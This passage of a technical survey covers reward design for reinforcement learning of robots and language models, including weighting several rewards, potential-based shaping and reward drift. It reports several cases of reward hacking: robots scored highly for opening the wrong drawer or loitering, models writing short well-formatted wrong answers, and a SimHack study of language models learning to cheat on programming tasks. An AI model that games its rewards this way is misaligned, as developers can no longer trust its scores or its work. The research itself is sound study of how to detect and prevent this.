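Luo and colleagues also found a repair that needs no outcome labels. After each rollout, the program loads the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and leaves the robot and the named object as they were. It then renders the images again, and the same frozen Robometer scores them. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so opening it no longer looks like progress.

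| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of competing rollouts | Wrong-object failures before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original images | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, original images | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered images | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The stacking rows show the arrangement in which wrong stacks had increased. Three runs on the re-rendered reward raised success in that arrangement from 19 to 82 per cent. On the drawer task, three runs raised success by 14.1 points, about as much as training on the simulator's measurement. On the real robot, these policies had about the same success rate as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the originals.

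Control runs showed that the repair worked because it put the objects back. When the researchers rendered the final state again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. They also tried withholding the reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, but 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer more than that. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25.

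The repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene. A policy trained in simulation can then run on a real robot, as in the drawer test, but training directly on a real robot would require another way to edit the video. Putting objects back also hides side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the glass is upright again in the images Robometer scores, so the reward can't discourage the accident. Discouraging it would require a separate penalty.

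### What the check can miss

The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task also has results from a real robot. The researchers did one to eight training runs per reward. They chose the layout for the main drawer experiment from twelve candidates using a fixed rule, which required the starting policy to succeed sometimes but not nearly always. This left room for improvement, but the results may differ for a policy that almost never or almost always succeeds.

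The check also finds only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label. If the developers of the drawer policy had recorded only success and failure, the average failure would have scored about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32. The check would have flagged nothing, because the many low-scoring failures would have outweighed the wrong-drawer ones in the average. Watching the highest-scoring failures before choosing the labels can reveal an unexpected kind of failure, but only if the starting policy already produces it.

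Training can also make a rare behaviour common, and its starting frequency poorly predicts how soon that will happen. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack*, with 325 training runs on language models that could cheat on programming tasks. They recorded when a model first cheated on at least half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The same starting model could also reach it at very different times, depending on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate.

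Deng and colleagues predicted the median time to reach that point with a relative error of 11.3 per cent, but they first had to fit their simulator to complete training runs on the same set of tasks. The drawer check doesn't need those runs, but it predicts only whether a known failure will become more common, not when, so developers still need to label new rollouts as training continues.

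## Setting weights over several rewards

Many training systems combine several rewards, for example to penalize side effects such as a knocked-over glass. A success signal from a simulator or a sensor is usually accurate but rare, so developers add a VLM score at every step to guide early learning. They add format rewards when a program has to read the agent's output, and safety penalties for collisions or forbidden actions. The learning algorithm, however, usually needs a single number. *Scalarization* turns the rewards into that number, usually with a weighted sum:

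R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where r₁ to r_K are the rewards and w₁ to w_K are their weights.

### What a weighted sum discards

Adding rewards together can make different results indistinguishable. Suppose a language model earns one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. With equal weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length gets the same total as a wrong answer that succeeds only on format. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO can't recover the difference, because if the other rollouts in a group stay the same, a rollout's advantage depends only on the total of its rewards. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BalCapRL*.

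A weighted sum of rewards can't favor some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose one robot policy scores 1 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy's weighted score is always 0.45, while at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this limitation as a reason for changing the weights during training. The limitation matters less if only averages count, because a policy that chooses between the two extremes with equal probability would average 0.5 on both rewards. But the robot's owner may prefer a robot that is always moderately careful to one that is reckless half the time.

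### Nominal and effective weights

Suppose a designer adds a success verdict of 0 or 1 to a progress score from 0 to 100, with a weight of 1 for each. A failed attempt with a progress score of 85 gets a total of 85, while a successful one with a progress score of 80 gets 81. Despite the equal weights, the verdict has little effect on the total because it can add at most 1 point.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward influences GRPO. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

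wᵢσᵢ / √(w₁²σ₁² + … + w_K²σ_K²),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i. The *effective weight* of a reward is therefore wᵢσᵢ, its nominal weight times its spread. If the progress score has a standard deviation of 40 and the verdict one of 0.4, the spread differs by a factor of 100. The correlations are then 0.99995 for the progress score and 0.01 for the verdict.

Dividing the progress score by 100 would make the two equal, but only for a while. A yes-or-no reward that a policy earns with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.14 when 2 per cent of rollouts succeed, 0.5 when half do, and 0.14 again at 98 per cent. So as the policy improves, the effective weight of success more than triples and then falls back, even if the nominal weight stays the same. A collision penalty has no influence on a group of rollouts without a collision, however large its weight.

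Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score on test texts from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. The researchers attribute this to the larger spread of the readability scores, which they measured while training a different model on the same task. The readability measure also contributed to the problem because it assigned high scores to English text.

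A reward can have a large spread because it is noisy rather than informative. In a simple experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a policy to choose among 50 options using three rewards that reflected the same underlying values with different amounts of noise. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the total.

### When waiting earns more than finishing

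A robot receives its rewards step by step, so the length of an episode also affects the balance between them. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode at step 50, while an unfinished episode lasts 200 steps. The robot also gets a VLM bonus of 0.01ρ at every step, where ρ is the weight of the VLM score. Without discounting, finishing earns 1 + 0.5ρ and never finishing earns 2ρ.

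| ρ | Finishing | Loitering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Loitering yields more reward than finishing once ρ exceeds 2/3, although the bonus at each step is then still less than a hundredth of the reward for finishing. Even if the VLM's score correctly measured how close the robot is to finishing, the best policy would still be to stop just short of the goal.

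The critical value also depends on settings that seem unrelated to the weights. If the episode limit were 1,000 steps, loitering would earn the higher total reward once ρ exceeded about 0.11. With the original limit, a discount factor of 0.99 would raise the critical value to about 1.3, because most of the loitering rewards come late.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a guiding reward without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every state. In the example, Φ could be ρ times the VLM's score. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

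F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The discounted bonuses therefore add up to

γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential at the end of every episode is set to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy can't influence its starting state. In the example without discounting, finishing now earns 1 − Φ(s₀) and loitering earns −Φ(s₀), so finishing is better by 1 for any value of ρ.

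The result depends on details that are easy to get wrong:

- The γ in the bonus has to be the one that the learning algorithm uses.
- The final potential has to be 0 however the episode ends, including at a time limit. Otherwise a robot that waits in a high-scoring position could keep a bonus that a robot with a less impressive final image loses.
- The program has to subtract the same number for a state that it added one step earlier. If a VLM's answers vary, the program should store each score instead of asking again.

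In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in a loop to collect them repeatedly. Without discounting, potential-based bonuses add up to zero over a complete loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates of future return. A good potential helps the agent early in training, while a poor one misleads it at first but doesn't change what it is learning to do.

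For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't replace a task reward. If the VLM score is the only reward, the bonuses add up to the same total for every policy, so no policy can improve on another. If the task reward comes from a success detector with false positives, shaping doesn't correct them. Shaping also doesn't help GRPO when each rollout gets a single advantage based on its whole return. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the bonuses add the same amount to each, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

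*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used bonuses that are simpler than potential-based ones but can change the best policy. Developers who use these simpler bonuses have to choose the weights carefully.

### Weights chosen by hand

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, trained simulated robot arms on eight tasks with the kind of sum that can reward loitering:

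r = r_task + ρ · r_VLM.

The task reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and ρ was 0.05 for every task. The VLM reward could approach 1 at each step, so 20 steps with top scores added about as much reward as one success.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that irrelevant actions often get small but steady positive scores, which an agent can accumulate instead of making progress. Rather than lower ρ, they changed the score itself:

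r_VLM = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (score − θ))).

The threshold θ is the 97th percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the robot has achieved little. A score 0.05 below θ becomes 0.007, and a score 0.05 above it becomes 0.993. Without this transformation, the robots learned more slowly, and performance on a button-pressing task collapsed during training. Policies trained with it and two other improvements to the VLM score matched or exceeded those trained on hand-written rewards in several tasks. The threshold only removes the reward for loitering in low-scoring positions, so a robot that waits in a high-scoring one still collects almost 0.05 per step.

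A developer can also run a sweep, which means training with several values of ρ and keeping the best policy. The number of training runs grows quickly as rewards are added. Three rewards have two independent ratios between their weights, so trying five values of each takes 25 runs. Choosing the best of the 25 policies also requires some measure of the true reward.

### Weights proposed by a language model

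Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, automated this search for simulated robots. As in *Eureka*, a language model writes reward code, but here it writes separate modules, each for one aspect of the task. The reward is a weighted sum of selected modules. The system sets the weights from two kinds of evidence:

1. The language model selects modules and proposes a weight for each one.
2. After a training run, the program calculates how closely each module's reward followed the policy's performance over time. It allows for a delay between the two and also compares their changes.
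3. The program smooths both measures over successive rounds and combines them into one score per module.
4. It selects the modules with the highest scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and uses the scores as weights.

This system's average performance was 25.2 per cent above the best competing method in one group of 7 tasks and 6.6 per cent above it in another group of 10. Results were mixed across individual tasks, and the system came first in 4 tasks in the first group and only 2 in the second.

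To test the weighting, Liu, Wang and colleagues let the language model set the weights on its own for three tasks. Performance averaged 63.9 per cent of the full system's. Most of the drop came from stacking blocks, where the score fell from 0.313 to 0.044, but the full system's results on that task varied widely between training runs. On the other two tasks, performance averaged about 89 per cent of the full system's.

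The method needs the simulator's measure of performance throughout the search, and a real robot often has no such measure. A correlation with performance doesn't prove that a module is harmless, because a module that also rewarded opening the wrong drawer, as Robometer did, could still earn a high weight.

### Normalizing each reward separately

The evidence for the remaining methods comes from language models, apart from one experiment with a VLM that writes captions. These models usually receive rewards for a finished answer, so the results don't show how well the methods would work for a robot that can prolong an episode to collect more reward.

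GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalizes the total within each group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same approach without the batch-wide rescaling.

Two rollouts, A and B, and two yes-or-no rewards are enough to show what GRPO loses. The table leaves out the final rescaling.

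| Rewards of A | Rewards of B | Advantage of B in GRPO | Advantage of B in GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | +1 | +2 |

In GRPO, B gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation of the total removes the difference. GDPO gives B an advantage of 1 for one reward and 2 for both. (Liu, Dong and colleagues use a slightly larger standard deviation, which gives 0.71 and 1.41.) But GDPO also loses some distinctions. If every rollout in a group earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, the normalized values cancel and all advantages are zero.

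When models were trained on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and short answers, GDPO gave accuracy on AIME competition problems up to 6.3 per cent higher than GRPO did for one model and up to 2.3 per cent higher for another. In the translation task, separate normalization kept the Llama model writing Japanese. A language-model judge preferred its translations to the starting model's in 68.8 per cent of cases, compared with 35.6 per cent after GRPO.

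Separate normalization makes the effective weights roughly equal, and a designer can then multiply the normalized rewards by weights of their own. But Liu, Dong and colleagues found that even this may not work when one reward is much easier to earn than another. The model often concentrates on the easy reward, even if the hard one has a larger weight. Their remedy is to make the easy reward conditional:

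r_easy counts only if r_hard ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise,

where t is a threshold. A robot could, for example, receive a bonus for smooth movement only after closing the pot. This would also remove the incentive to loiter, but the bonus could no longer guide a robot that has never succeeded. Ye and colleagues used a similar condition for image captions. Their reward for good language counts only if the caption's length is within set limits relative to a reference caption.

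Normalization creates a new problem once the policy has mastered a reward, because it magnifies the chance variation that remains. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) gives an example with four rollouts. One reward is almost at its maximum and varies only by chance, by up to 0.05. Only the first rollout earns the other reward. After normalization, the chance variation counts as −1.41 for the first rollout and +1.41 for the second, while the real success counts as +1.73 and −0.58. The second rollout therefore gets the higher total, 0.84 against 0.32. GRPO would have ranked these two correctly, because it keeps the chance variation small relative to the real success.

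### Constraints with learned multipliers

Some requirements are easier to state as a limit than as a weight. A designer may want a robot to avoid collisions in at least 95 per cent of rollouts without knowing how many completed tasks a collision should cost. The problem is then

maximize E[r₀] subject to E[r_j] ≥ b_j for each constraint j,

where r₀ is the main reward and b_j is the minimum for reward r_j. The Lagrangian method turns each constraint into a term λ_j · (r_j − b_j) in the sum. The multiplier λ_j acts as a weight, and training adjusts it:

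λ_j ← max(0, λ_j + η · (b_j − E[r_j])).

If the robot avoids collisions in only 85 per cent of rollouts and η is 1, the multiplier rises by 0.1 per update. The multiplier falls again once the robot exceeds 95 per cent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses chosen weights for the goals that can be traded against each other and learned multipliers for the hard constraints.

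Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to counter over-optimization. A reward model is a useful proxy only up to a certain score, so they gave each reward model a target score and let the multipliers keep the policy near it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplemented the method, describes the multipliers as ranging from −1 to 1, where a negative multiplier penalizes further increases in the score. The paper also reports that the function that kept the multipliers within this range slowed their adjustment, so they stayed high for too long after the policy had met a constraint. Clipping the multipliers at −1 and 1 instead avoided this problem.

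The method still needs information about the true reward. To find the target score, the reimplementation first trained a policy on the reward model alone and compared the reward model's scores with those of a gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single training run, which avoids the preliminary runs.

Learned multipliers don't guarantee that the final policy meets the constraints. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee holds only on average over the policies produced during training, and that averaging the parameters of large models doesn't produce a policy with that guarantee. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds the limit. The constraint still covers only the average over rollouts, so a robot could keep its average force within the limit and occasionally crush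 an object.

### Weights that change during training

Policies learn some rewards faster than others, so a fixed weight may be too high for an easy reward later in training. Lu and colleagues update the weights at every step from the gradients, which are the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to change to raise each reward fastest. If gᵢ is the gradient for reward i, the update multiplies its weight by

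exp(c · Iᵢ), with Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + g_K),

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant c sets the speed. A reward gains weight if there is still much to learn about it, which makes its own gradient large, or if learning it also helps with the others.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight for conciseness soon fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the adaptive weights reached 83.6 per cent accuracy, the same as fixed weights that favoured accuracy, but answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831. With another algorithm, RLOO, answers were also shorter, but accuracy was 1 percentage point lower than with the best fixed weights. All three rewards were 0 or 1. A reward on a larger scale would produce a larger gradient and therefore get a larger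 weight, so the method doesn't stop a reward's scale from affecting its effective weight.

Calculating a gradient for each reward takes a lot of compute. SAW uses only each reward's *coefficient of variation*, its standard deviation divided by its mean, and sets the reward's weight in proportion to it. If 98 per cent of answers have the right format and 20 per cent are correct, the coefficients are 0.14 and 2. Format then gets about 7 per cent of the weight and correctness 93 per cent.

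SAW improved accuracy only slightly when He and colleagues trained two Qwen models to call software tools. Adding it to GRPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent and the larger model's from 36.3 to 36.4 per cent. Adding it to GDPO raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points.

The rule could be risky with a learned success detector. A detector that marks 1 per cent of rollouts as successes has a coefficient of about 10, whether or not those rollouts really succeeded. SAW would therefore give the detector's output a large weight just when a weak policy produces few real successes.

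### When the total rises and accuracy falls

In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues described a failure they call *aggregation-induced reward hacking*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with GRPO and three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2, as the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

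This could happen even if none of the three rewards was faulty. The weighted sum had the right maximum, unlike in the loitering example, where the best policy under the sum is the wrong one. A correct, well-formatted answer of acceptable length would have earned 3 points, but a short wrong answer earned 2 and was easy to produce. Once such answers filled most groups, GRPO had few correct ones to reinforce, and the model stopped improving before it reached the best policy.

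Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training from three signals:

- *Relative shortfall* is how far a reward's average lies below the average of all the rewards.
- *Volatility* is how much a reward varies compared with its average.
- *Recent progress* is how much its average has changed since the previous step.

The program turns the signals into three factors and multiplies them. Rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving get more weight, and the weights always average 1. Suppose accuracy, format and length are yes-or-no rewards that average 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, and none is changing. With the default settings, accuracy gets a weight of 2.87 and the other two get 0.07 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer is then worth 0.13, and a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted is worth 2.87. With equal weights,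 the wrong answer was worth 2 and the correct one 1.

The next table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, on three sets of mathematics problems. DRBO is an earlier method, and the version shown gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
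| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model's accuracy was 55.9 before training. It fell to 37.5 with equal weights and rose 4.8 points to 60.7 with AMRP, so much of AMRP's advantage over equal weights came from avoiding damage. The damage also depended on the algorithm. With PPO, accuracy was 54.3 with equal weights and 57.8 with AMRP.

Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to between 56 and 57. For answers that cite sources, AMRP also improved both the correctness and the citation quality of a Llama model, raising the mean of the two scores from 59.2 to 75.6.

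### Priorities that training data can't supply

On the mathematics problems, AMRP's policy had the highest accuracy but a lower mean (66.8) than the policy trained with equal weights (75.4). Yuan and colleagues consider AMRP better because they care most about correct answers, which is a sensible priority for mathematics but doesn't follow from the rewards.

AMRP's policy was 23.2 points better on accuracy and about 24.5 points worse on both format and length. If format and length count equally, AMRP's policy is better for anyone who gives accuracy more than about 51 per cent of the total weight, and worse for everyone else. A tutor would probably choose it, but a company whose software rejects every badly formatted answer might not. Both would see the same averages, spreads and gradients during training, so no method that uses only those statistics could give each of them the right weights.

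Adaptive methods also prioritise some rewards over others. AMRP gives more weight to whichever reward lags behind, which is useful when that reward is accuracy. But if a robot had rewards for success, safety and speed, and its motors were too slow to earn the top speed score, AMRP would tend to keep shifting weight to speed throughout training. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid, and they have not tested it on robots.

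Most of these methods let designers state what matters. Designers can multiply the weights in SAW and GDPO by their own or give AMRP a preferred ratio, and they set the limits in a constrained problem. Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9 with fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as format or length, and to 60.2 by giving AMRP the same ratio as a lasting preference. Automatic adjustment therefore helped the model learn what the designers wanted, but the designers still had to decide that accuracy came first.

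## Reward drift

Reward drift is a change during training in how much true reward a given score represents. It can happen because the reward itself changes, either by design, as in adaptive weighting methods, or by accident. It can also happen when the reward stays the same, because a fixed reward can become less accurate as the policy changes.

Let π_t be the policy after t updates, r̂_t the proxy reward at that point and R the true reward. The meaning of a score x is the average true reward of the rollouts that earn it,

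E[R(τ) | r̂_t(τ) = x],  with rollouts τ drawn from π_t.

This average can change because the function r̂_t changes, or because a new policy earns the score x with different rollouts.

### Four causes, and drift of the policy itself

With a frozen reward model, drift occurs when the policy moves to situations that the model scores incorrectly. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed, and a success detector passes 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures. The average reward is then 0.50, and 90 per cent of the rewards go to real successes. If the policy learns to fail in a way that the detector passes 60 per cent of the time, the average reward rises to 0.75. The success rate is still 50 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the rewards now go to real successes.

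Harder tasks or a changed environment can have the same effect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or answer format changes. In their survey of agents that operate computers, Hu and colleagues point out that updates and redesigns keep changing real interfaces. A frozen model that judges screenshots may therefore have to assess unfamiliar pages even if the policy stays the same.

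When developers retrain the reward model, the same rollout gets a new score, so the average reward in the logs may change abruptly. A sudden drop can be a correction if the old model scored rollouts too high.

Changing the weights changes the total reward but not the individual rewards. If the success reward averages 0.5 and the format reward averages 0.9, weights of 1 for both give a total of 1.4. Changing the weights to 1.5 for success and 0.5 for format lowers the total to 1.2, although the policy behaves as before. An engineer who logs only the total could mistake the drop for a decline in performance.

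The fourth cause is a change to a hosted model or its prompt. A company may replace the model without changing its name, or a colleague may edit the instruction. Editing the instruction can have a large effect. Gumbsch and colleagues compared two instructions on the can task. For a policy that succeeds half the time, their measured error rates imply an average reward of 0.63 with the generic instruction and 0.34 with the optimized one. In the logs, a change to the model or prompt looks like a jump in reward that matches no event in the training program.

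| Cause | Average reward in the logs | Old rollouts, scored again | Independently measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reaches situations that a frozen model misjudges | Usually rises smoothly | Same scores | Stalls or falls |
| Reward model retrained | May jump at each retraining | New scores | No immediate change |
| Weights changed | Total changes, separate rewards don't | New totals only | No immediate change |
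| Hosted model or prompt changed | May jump without a logged event | New scores | No immediate change |
| Policy drift alone | Rises or falls with success | Same scores | Rises or falls |

*Policy drift*, in the last row, is a change in the agent's behaviour. Every useful training run produces some, and it appears in the logs as a growing KL divergence from the starting policy. It can do damage even when the meaning of the reward stays fixed. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a language model to operate simulated apps by writing code, and rewarded it only if the result passed a fixed set of tests. Without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed to 0.038 after about 70 updates, and success on development tasks stalled at 81.6 per cent. With a light penalty, entropy stayed at 0.217 and success reached 87.3 per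 cent. Both runs used the same tests, so the stall was caused by policy drift and not reward drift.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows why retraining helps and what drawbacks it has. The policy chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the true reward is x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5. The reward model must be a straight line, which developers fit by least squares to the true rewards of the values the policy has tried.

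If the policy has tried values from 0 to 0.5, the fitted line is 0.5x + 0.04. It ranks every pair of values in this range correctly, so a test on held-out data from the same policy would find no ranking errors. But the slope is positive everywhere, so training drives the policy to x = 1, where the true reward is 0. A second fit on values from 0.5 to 1 gives the line 0.54 − 0.5x.

| x | True reward | Line fitted on 0 to 0.5 | Line fitted on 0.5 to 1 |
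|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The new line corrects the error at x = 1, where the score falls from 0.54 to 0.04. It also reverses the objective, so a policy that now trains until it stops improving goes all the way to x = 0, where the true reward is again 0. A third fit would send it back.

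Smaller steps avoid this. If the policy's recent values are spread evenly around a centre c, the fitted line has a slope of 1 − 2c. If training then moves the centre by η times this slope before the next fit, the centre's distance from the best value, 0.5, is multiplied by 1 − 2η. Starting from 0.25, the centre moves to 0.375, 0.4375 and so on towards 0.5 when η = 0.25, but alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 when η = 1.

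The example depends on the reward model being a line, which is too simple to match the true reward. A quadratic fitted to exact data from 0 to 0.5 would equal the true reward everywhere and would not need refitting. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a line, but they learn from limited and noisy data, so their predictions outside that data can still be wrong.

### The case for freezing and the case for refreshing

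A frozen reward model gives training a fixed objective. A score of 0.7 comes from the same function at the start and end of training, so developers can compare saved policies and separate runs. They can also repeat a run to find out why it failed, if they have their own copy of the reward model. Freezing requires no new labels, and it prevents the policy from influencing how the reward model changes. But the fixed objective can still be wrong. In the straight-line example, a frozen model would send every run to x = 1.

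In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared their usual method, which collects comparisons between clips throughout training, with a version that collected all of them at the beginning. To have enough runs, they let a program choose between clips according to the true score, with 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The version with only early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley went on endlessly. The researchers' explanation is that the policy encountered different situations as training went on, and the early data had captured only part of the true reward.

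A program supplied the labels, so human error can't explain the result. But the researchers trained the reward networks for each task only on early clips from agents with little or no skill, and such clips rarely show good play. A pretrained VLM has already been trained on much broader data. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against freezing a reward model trained only on beginners' play, but weaker evidence against freezing a large general one.

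Refreshing can become less frequent as training continues. Christiano and colleagues asked for many labels early on, then gradually reduced the rate so that it halved whenever the number of steps doubled. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. This makes training steadier when the reward model changes, but it makes the average reward nearly useless as a measure of progress.

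### Reusing old comparisons for a new policy

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrained the reward model without new human labels, which are expensive. They treat over-optimization as *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it later receives. People's preferences stay the same, but the reward model learned from answers by the starting policy π₀ and has to score answers by the current policy π. If the reward model can't represent the preferences exactly, the best fit for π₀'s answers generally isn't the best fit for π's, however much data there is.

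Their remedy gives each old comparison an *importance weight*. For a comparison between answers a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

w = [π(a) · π(b)] / [π₀(a) · π₀(b)].

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting one to write a, and three times as likely to write b, the comparison gets six times the weight. In the straight-line example, suppose the original data covered 0 to 1 but lay mostly below 0.5. Once the policy had moved above 0.5, the extra weight on the few points there would turn the slope negative. Reweighting could not make this correction if the data had no points above 0.5.

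Language models give every possible answer some probability, so the formula never divides by zero. But a finite data set still leaves out most answers, and a few large weights can dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error that contains a term proportional to W / √N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons. If W doubles, keeping that term constant takes four times as many comparisons.

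In practice, they trained in stages:

1. The policy trains on 100,000 samples with the current reward model.
2. The program retrains the reward model on the original comparisons with new weights.
3. The KL penalty now measures distance from the latest policy, where the new reward model should be most accurate.
4. The program resets the value function, which had learned to predict the old rewards, and training continues.

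The table shows the percentage of the trained policy's answers that a larger "gold" reward model preferred to a reference answer. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is from a single run.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
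| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method improved every policy, but the importance weights may account for only a small part of the improvement. To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and a weight of 10⁴⁰ into about 1.1. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training reached 59.6 per cent. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, raised this to 67.5 per cent. The full method reached 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 per cent with three. Most of the gain from the second stage therefore came from letting the policy move further. A weaker KL penalty throughout didn't match the full method, so moving the reference point in stages seems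 to matter.

Retraining more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset. Frequent small corrections work better in the straight-line example, but that example has no value function to reset.

The comparison also included RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers with automatically generated labels. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it reached 57.1 per cent, below ordinary training, although its results varied widely between runs. Retraining on fresh data may not improve the reward model if the labels are poor.

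### Changing the tasks and the reward during training

The tasks given to an agent that uses websites may change along with its policy. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained such agents in phases. After each phase, a language model wrote new tasks based on those the agent had failed, and a filter kept the ones with a predicted chance of success between 5 and 75 per cent, according to the value function.

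A learned reward model judged the agent's own attempts at these tasks. It received the instruction, the list of past actions and the code of the final web page, and gave a reward of 1 if it assigned "YES" a higher probability than "NO". Each phase brought new tasks and a changed policy, and either could give the reward model inputs unlike those it was trained on. In each phase, the KL penalty penalized the policy for diverging from the previous phase's policy, as in DeepSeekMath's iterative version.

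The success rate of an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.8 to 42.4 per cent on 165 test tasks, so the reward was accurate enough for a large improvement. But the system stored attempts it had judged successful and trained on them again in later phases. A false positive could therefore keep influencing the policy long after the phase that produced it.

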